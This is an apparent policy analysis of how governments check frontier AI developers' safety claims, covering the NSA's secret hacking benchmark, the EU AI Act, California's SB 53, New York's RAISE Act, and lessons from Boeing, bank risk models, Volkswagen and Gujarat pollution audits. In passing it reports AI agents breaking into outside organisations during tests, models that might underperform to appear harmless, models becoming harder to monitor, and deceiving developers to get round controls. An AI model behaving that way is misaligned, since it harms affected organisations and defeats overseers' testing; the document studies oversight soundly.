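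| "Super intelligence" order (29 September) | No change | No change | No change |
| Industry accord (29 September) | Outside auditors assess companies' controls | None | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force (4 October) | No new tests announced at its launch | None announced at its launch | Companies told to report incidents |

Incident reporting could become the most useful of these changes. Reports give evidence about how a company's safeguards perform in daily use, which pre-release tests can't supply, and a series of break-ins by models rated below Critical would be a reason to re-examine the rating. However, the company usually finds out about an incident first, so unless the government can inspect the company's logs, it will learn mainly about incidents that the company noticed and chose to report.

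### Is the NSA's test independent?

The NSA's benchmark partly qualifies as verification, because much of the evidence is outside the developer's control. The developer doesn't write the benchmark's questions, choose its cut-off or decide whether a high score counts. The NSA can also choose the targets itself, so it doesn't have to work out what OpenAI means by a "hardened" target. A government threshold is therefore an improvement on reading a company's system card.

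The developer still controls which models it submits and which version of each. A low score would mislead the NSA, as it would any other tester, if that version refuses to hack or underperforms to appear harmless. The agency has the skills to notice some of these problems, and its staff can draw out a model's abilities with tools and a lot of computing power. But they can't retrain the model or examine its internals unless the developer provides that access.

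The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model could make it much easier to produce a pathogen and still fall outside the order. Loss of control is not covered either, except where a model would escape by hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Hacking is a sensible place to start, since the NSA may know more than developers about which attacks work, but testing for it cannot replace checking the other thresholds in developers' frameworks.

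Even within cybersecurity, an NSA result would check a developer's rating only if someone compared the two. Suppose the NSA designated a model that its developer had rated below High. That could be evidence that the developer underrated the model, and the public government tests of 2026 produced no such evidence. But the two thresholds might just measure different things. An outsider would need both definitions to tell, and the NSA's is secret.

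The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the role and the expertise to catch a mistake. But the order doesn't clearly give the director both jobs. Its wording seems to have the director set the threshold and leave decisions about particular models to "the Federal Government". IAPS and Tech Policy Press instead read it as having several agencies, including the NSA, set the threshold, while the director decides which models cross it. Either way, the NSA will probably have a large part in both decisions, even if its director doesn't make both alone.

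Many regulators both write and enforce rules, but they generally publish the rules, and a company can challenge a decision in court. Here the standard is classified, and under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The lack of any outside check is therefore a bigger problem than the combination of roles.

The federation's remedy is to add assessors from federally funded research and development centres, non-government organisations that do long-term research for a particular agency. It suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would examine the evaluation, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.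 The federal government approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

This would take some time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days. It would also provide independence from only one side. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that these centres must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports them. The federation itself considers it an advantage that the centres have working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking. A centre that relies on the Pentagon for most of its income may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, that its test is flawed.

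Using centres that other departments sponsor would help. The Energy Department's national laboratories, for example, already work with CAISI on testing and have less reason to please the NSA. But these assessors would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting a political decision to ignore the results.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This is easier to justify than publishing the benchmark, because a list of qualifications gives attackers little help. Published criteria would let a rural hospital or a small bank see whether it qualifies, and would make favouritism easier to spot. The order mentions such organisations as possible users of covered models.

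### How much of a test has to be secret?

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published tasks based on flaws that software makers hadn't fixed, it would be giving attackers instructions. The choice of targets could also reveal which foreign systems the agency can break into.

Publishing test questions also spoils them. A developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by collecting them with other data from the internet, and the model's score then overstates its ability. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it also tested Astra on newer flaws. Developers who wanted to avoid designation would have an incentive to train a model to fail the tasks, which is much harder if they don't know what the tasks are.

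A secret cut-off is harder to defend. It prevents gaming by companies that might otherwise adjust a model to score just below the cut-off, but as long as submission is voluntary, a company that wants to avoid designation can just not submit its model. Secrecy would protect the government much more under a mandatory system. For now, it also keeps honest developers from working out whether they should ask for a test.

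The main argument for publishing is that tests contain mistakes. There were flaws in one of OpenAI's protein tests, in UK AISI's Zero Energy and in several early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Outsiders could take these flaws into account because the testers or reviewers described them. If the NSA makes a similar mistake, only people with a security clearance can find it, and even they may never see the test.

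Publication would also help convince people that the government is checking companies honestly. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Many people would doubt an unexplained announcement that an OpenAI model was below the government's threshold, though the donation doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result.

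Allies have a more practical interest, because Washington's restrictions in June cut them off from Mythos 5 and a covered designation could give American officials a reason to delay the next model. Britain might learn the basis for a designation through its close intelligence relationship with the United States. The EU AI Office, which has a legal duty to supervise the same developers, would find it harder to use a result that it couldn't see or repeat.

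Most of these benefits don't require publishing the tasks. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy included success rates, costs and known faults in the test, which is enough for an outsider to judge how much the result shows. After a model's release, the NSA could publish the same kind of information, along with the threshold in words and the number of models it had tested. It could withhold anything about an unpatched flaw until the software's maintainers fix it. CAISI published results of this kind before June, and its reports on the two Chinese models show that it still can when the White House allows it.

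## What do existing laws let governments check?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act give developers enforceable duties, while Executive Order 14409 does not. The three laws require the largest developers to manage severe risks but let each developer set its own thresholds. Under this delegation of safety standards, a company must have a standard but decides what to put in it.

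A government can delegate more or less of the decision:

- The company publishes its own standard and must follow it. The state can punish a broken promise but not a weak one.
- The company writes the standard, but a regulator must approve it before the company can rely on it.
- The state writes the standard and the company must meet it.

California and New York require only that a company publish its standard and follow it. EU law goes further. The AI Office doesn't approve a developer's framework before a release, but it can decide afterwards that the developer has failed in its general duty to reduce systemic risk, and it can demand changes. The government writes the NSA's classified threshold itself, but crossing it doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

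### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten matters (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These include how the company defines its thresholds, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum for any of the ten, so a company could choose a very high threshold and still comply.

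The requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks is new. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. Now California's attorney general, and only the attorney general, can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and far less for the leading developers.

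Before or when it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. California can therefore learn something about unreleased models, but only through the developer's own conclusions.

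The state is more likely to learn about hidden conduct from employees. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff responsible for safety risks who tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. For example, a member of a test team would know if the company had given the team two days and a small budget, which the company doesn't have to disclose in its published summaries.

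The state will probably learn less from incident reports. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally has to meet the law's definition of catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the incident fitted that category.

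New York's law is now nearly a copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. More importantly, the final text doesn't prohibit large developers from deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 had included that prohibition, which set a minimum standard, although a vague one.

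The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law in a few useful ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will administer the law. The office can write regulations and may consider requiring more reporting, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about safety. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

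### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and defines risk levels, mainly by what its models can do. The company chooses these levels itself but must justify them to a regulator, and it should release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

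Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. The others have to show that they comply in some other way. The AI Omnibus amendments left these duties in place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

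Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. It may then evaluate the model to check compliance if the documents it has gathered are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. A warning from the Scientific Panel, the AI Office's outside advisers, can prompt such an investigation. The panel can issue a warning by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific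 Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026 spells out what access means. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows the Commission to request:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
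- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it
- every level of access that the company's own employees have

This amounts to white-box access, which developers rarely give outside testers voluntarily. The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would reveal the testers' activity, so the company can't learn which tests to prepare for. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has had a contract with the developer or a competitor in the previous 12 months. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the company broke the law.

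| | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government enforce it? | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who sets the threshold? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Must it meet a minimum level? | No figure, but the AI Office can find that a developer has not reduced risk enough | No | No |
| What must the developer disclose? | Framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and more on request | Framework, changes and risk summaries to the public; internal-use summaries to the state | As in California, plus ownership and contacts |
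| May the state demand access to the model? | Yes, including the weights | No | No |
| Who audits? | AI Office or experts it appoints; the Code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Nobody is required to | Nobody is required to |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
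| Can the state stop a release? | Yes | Not under this law | Only for failure to file a disclosure statement or pay the office's costs |

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how some of the most advanced developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks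 a fine if it ignores that one too.

The most serious cases concern accidents during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

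By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which UK AISI's tests of Astra had suggested. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could begin that month. The Commission had not announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation of any model by then.

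These cases may show how much the AI Act covers. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers agents that escape from a test. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, which suggests the company was less sure, though it may only have been cautious. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have much less power over the period when a developer first discovers what a model can do, and it might be unable to supervise models that a company never sells.

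There is less to report in the United States, where New York's law isn't in force yet and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The lack of cases doesn't show that every company has complied, because few outsiders would know about a violation. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027 at the earliest.

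The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Congress could still override both New York's law and California's SB 53, which expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

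SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a developer. The Pentagon writes secrecy and usage terms into its AI contracts, so it could in principle release a supplier from some of California's requirements without going to Congress or a court. The scope of this exception would depend on what a judge considers a strict conflict.

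### A threshold that moves before a release

A hypothetical case shows what each regulator could do. A developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a private set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 60%. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company raises the cut-off to 70%. On Wednesday 10 March, it releases the model with only its ordinary safeguards. The company is large enough that both state laws apply to it, and it has signed the EU's Code.

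In California, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by 10 March. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework and justify the change, so the public may not learn that the threshold has moved until three weeks after the model goes on sale. Anyone could then compare the two versions of the framework. They might still not learn how close the model came to the threshold, because the developer could report in the summary that the model was below it without giving the score.

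The attorney general couldn't sue on the grounds that 70% is too high. The state would need to show that the company missed a deadline, misled the public or broke its own framework. The last claim would depend on which version of the framework applied on 10 March, which SB 53 doesn't settle. The company would argue that it had already adopted the 70% rule. The state could reply that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, and that the published version still said 50%. Even if the state won, it could collect at most $1 million for that violation, and the model would stay on sale. A careful company would avoid the dispute by publishing the new version on 9 March.

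New York would have the same documents and deadlines, and much the same argument. Its office might learn of the change sooner if it had already made a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office couldn't test the model either. The maximum penalty would rise to $3 million only if the company had broken the law before.

The AI Office would know more, and earlier. Under the Code, a company gives the office any update to its framework within five business days, in this case by Monday 8 March, two days before the release. The company must also send it a report on the model. The AI Office could demand the transcripts, run the hacking tasks itself and ask staff to explain the change. If it decided that the company had not adequately protected against a systemic risk, it could require safeguards or have the model withdrawn.

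It would still have to show why a score of 60% is dangerous, because the AI Act contains no figure either. The company's old threshold would be good evidence, since the company itself had thought that a score of 50% called for more protection. But a company can have honest reasons to raise a threshold. For instance, the tasks might have leaked into the training data, inflating the model's score. An outsider can check that explanation by testing the model on new tasks with its safeguards disabled, but only the AI Office has the legal power to demand the access needed for such a test.

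The AI Office could not do any of this in two days. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer, and in December it was still assessing their answers. At that speed, the model would have been on sale for months before the AI Office reached a decision. The emergency power is faster, but a changed number in a company's policy would hardly justify using it without other evidence of serious harm.

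### Why let companies write the standard?

One argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they see a model's abilities first and have run far more tests than any government. California's legislature listed "leverage industry expertise" among its aims. It also found that the main developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the law could build on existing documents.

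The other argument is that AI capabilities can outpace legislation. A capability threshold that a legislature wrote in 2024 would probably describe tests that every leading model now passes. Even testers struggle to keep up, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy, and a statute is harder to revise than a test. The EU, for example, postponed its detailed rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, while its duties on general-purpose models, where developers write their own frameworks, began on time. Even a simple threshold of 10²⁶ operations may become outdated, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour ones that outsiders can verify.

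Both arguments support letting companies draft thresholds more than letting them make the final decision. A company may know best whether a model can break into a bank, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. It also gains from setting the threshold high. A regulator could still use most of the company's expertise by letting it draft the threshold and rejecting the result if necessary. The regulator would need enough staff to judge each framework quickly, and the AI Office is still hiring.

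The objection to California's approach is that enforcing companies' promises rewards them for making weak ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain score, and another writes that it "may consider" stopping. If both models reach the score and both companies carry on, only the first company has broken the law, even though both took the same risk.

There is some evidence that developers have weakened their promises, but not that the law caused them to. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. But OpenAI had added its clause about competitors before the law existed, and competition explains both changes at least as well as fear of a $1 million penalty.

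Publication gives companies some reason not to weaken their frameworks. A company that does so must disclose the change within 30 days and give a reason, which journalists, customers and its own staff can read. This is better than a policy the company could quietly ignore, and it costs the state very little. But it works only when readers can tell that a change weakens the framework. Anyone can tell when the threshold is a clear number, as in the invented case. If a company replaces a rule with "our overall assessment", even an expert may not be able to tell whether the threshold has moved.

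EU law reduces this problem because the AI Office can judge a developer's safeguards against a general duty as well as against the developer's own promises. A vague framework gives a developer less protection when the regulator can test the model itself, though in practice this depends on how often the regulator does so. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until the AI Office carries out its first compulsory evaluation, developers can reasonably expect it to judge them mainly on documents they wrote.

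## What has happened when other industries checked their own safety?

Regulators of aircraft, banks and cars have long let companies do much of their own checking, and the Indian state of Gujarat let polluting factories hire their own auditors. Crashes, loan defaults and repeat measurements later showed that, in all four cases, checks the companies controlled had missed or hidden serious problems. A randomised trial in Gujarat then got auditors to report far more honestly, mainly by changing who chose them, who paid them and who rechecked their work.

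### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new airliner, but it authorises Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new flight control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) says broke an FAA requirement. The sensor gave false readings on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

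The FAA saw mostly what Boeing pointed out. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the agency had relied on Boeing to identify significant changes and so had not focused on MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA first reserved the right to review the software itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The agency's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, when some of them first fully understood how it worked.

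Boeing also changed MCAS during flight tests in 2016, increasing how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. According to the inspector general's 2020 timeline, Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

Aviation's strict numerical threshold was sound, but it didn't prevent any of this. The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies only to failures classed as catastrophic. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction in normal flight as "major", a lower category, because it wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised that assumption in 2019.

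Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was weak. It didn't ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were adequately independent, and FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and a lack of transparency at Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An international panel found that the FAA had delegated too much, but AVweb's *Review Panel* notes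 that the panel wanted to improve the system, not replace it. That was reasonable, since American aviation had built an excellent safety record while delegating much of its certification.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS, though most of that went to airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, thought the FAA itself was still too lenient. They complained that Boeing had kept building aircraft with a sensor alert that didn't work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet, and had concealed the fault for over a year. They asked the inspector general to examine why the FAA had not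 acted.

### Banks that calculated their own risk

Banks must hold capital, money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to, and they must hold more of it for riskier loans. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, large banks could estimate the risk of their loans with their own models once a supervisor had approved those models. A bank that reported lower risk could hold less capital and lend more.

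Bank supervisors could see banks' risk models and estimates, but they had to wait years to find out how many borrowers defaulted. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compared the estimates with actual defaults in Germany. Supervisors there had approved the models in stages, so the same bank often had some loans under its own model and others under the older, simpler rules. The banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the others, although the banks had reported them as safer.

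A financial crisis wouldn't explain why loans under the two systems differed, although it could make honest estimates look too low by raising defaults everywhere. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the true risk and reported a lower one to the regulator.

A similar problem affected banks' trading. Each bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded the reported figure more often after their capital had fallen, when reporting higher risk would have cost them most.

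Supervisors do check these trading estimates against results, but the check is weak. In a year of 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model should exceed its limit about 2.5 times, and the standard rules raise its capital requirement if it does so five times or more. Suppose the model is badly wrong, and the bank exceeds the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as the model predicts. If the days are independent, there is still about a 44% chance that the bank exceeds the limit four times or fewer in a year and supervisors miss the error.

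In response, the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 that a bank's own models could not reduce its total measured risk below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The European Central Bank also sent inspectors to 65 banks to examine their models, in about 200 investigations that ended in 2021. The review raised the banks' measured risk by about €275 billion, or 12%. Supervisors had approved many of these models years earlier, so their approval had not guaranteed that the estimates were right.

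### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Carmakers test their own models for pollution and send the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. In the official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed both when the company tested them and when regulators repeated the tests.

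In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published a study of emissions from three diesel cars, which they had fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the emissions standard in a California state laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard, which showed that a diesel could be clean on the road.

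Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models until it explained the excess pollution.

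The EPA had rechecked the company's results, but under the same conditions, so the software distorted its results too. Afterwards the agency told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions it would not announce. The EU introduced road tests for new models from 2017, and since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of compensation to owners.

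### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

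Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

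- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

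Under the old system, 29% of audit readings across all the pollutants falsely showed that the factory complied. For soot and dust from boilers, audits showed 7% of factories above the limit, while repeat measurements showed 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the audited readings fell just under the limit. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would usually cost to take the samples.

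Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful about the factories the researchers had assigned them to than about the factories that had hired them. The researchers could therefore rule out that the improvement came from better auditors joining the trial.

The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%, a figure that doesn't appear in the journal article. The size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because part of the effect comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the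 difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if reports were honest. The board threatened to close a factory or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over. Accurate information seems to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected a severe penalty.

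The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every treated factory got all four. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

Gujarat's reform took longer than the experiment. The state's board approved the changes in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and let the government bar auditors who falsify data. Government inspections continue, and an official's report overrides an auditor's if they conflict. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so they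 don't themselves guarantee a fixed fee or a central fund.

### When delegated checking worked

| Case | Who chose and paid the checkers? | Did anyone independently recheck? | What could the state's experts do? | What penalties followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing employed them | Not MCAS in detail, until after the first crash | Review what Boeing and their own managers brought to them | $2.5 billion settlement after the crashes |
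| Bank risk models | Banks used their own staff | Supervisors did, but losses took years to appear | Approve models, and later inspect them on site | Mostly higher capital requirements |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen ran its own tests | Yes, but at first only with the known test | Retest cars and refuse approval | $4.3 billion in US penalties |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Rarely | Inspect factories, but they mostly ignored the audits | Severe on paper for auditors |
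| Gujarat, trial | Researchers chose; a central fund paid | Yes, 20% of readings, unannounced | Punish factories using more accurate reports | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors; closure warnings or loss of electricity for the worst factories |

Only the Gujarat trial isolates the effect of changing the rules, and it changed several at once. The other cases are failures that became famous, so they can't show how often delegation fails. They show that it can fail when a company chooses a lenient checker, describes a dangerous change as minor, or learns what the test looks like.

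Rechecking was useful only when the company couldn't predict or control it. The EPA's repeat tests gave false reassurance because Volkswagen's engineers knew the test in advance. In Gujarat, factories knew the dates of ordinary audits and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, but the repeat visits were unannounced.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, supports the case for outside checks. It compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical records. The Pentagon once let contractors certify their own protection of sensitive data. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic controls such as multifactor authentication, and the Pentagon now requires many contractors to undergo outside assessments.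 Health officials also found widespread failings when they began auditing organisations that had been assessing themselves.

Outside checks need staff. The number of investigators enforcing the medical privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, even though breaches and complaints rose sharply. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable overseer, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. But they had too little public data to say which regimes produced the best security, so their study is better evidence on how companies come to break the rules than on how to prevent a disaster.

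### Does the comparison hold for AI?

There is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The Gujarat auditors and the engineers who checked them measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings suggested dishonesty or carelessness. Two honest teams testing the same AI model can get very different results if one allows it 20 times as many tokens. A bonus for matching a second team's result would therefore reward testers for using the same token budget, even if it was too small. Rechecking can still show whether a developer ran the test it described and reported the score correctly. It can't establish that the test measures the danger, just as Volkswagen's laboratory results didn't establish how much its cars polluted on the road.

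The banking comparison is weaker still, because AI has no record of catastrophes to test forecasts against. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 loans will default and 1.5% do, a supervisor sees 150 defaults instead of 100. But if a developer puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the true chance is one in 1,000, the regulator has about a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 years. It would then have no reason from experience to doubt the estimate. Regulators can compare forecasts with outcomes for smaller, more frequent events, such as filter failures or agents breaking into systems they shouldn't touch. However, accurate forecasts of those events don't prove that the estimate for a catastrophe is right.

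AI products also change faster than aircraft. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX and still lost track of a change to one piece of software. UK AISI received a much stronger version of Mythos Preview within about a month of testing the first version. A regulator that approves a model once and relies on the developer to report significant changes would lose track of changes more often than the FAA did. Keeping up with changes is hard even in a slow-moving industry. The inspector general's website still lists as open a 2021 recommendation that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft designs.

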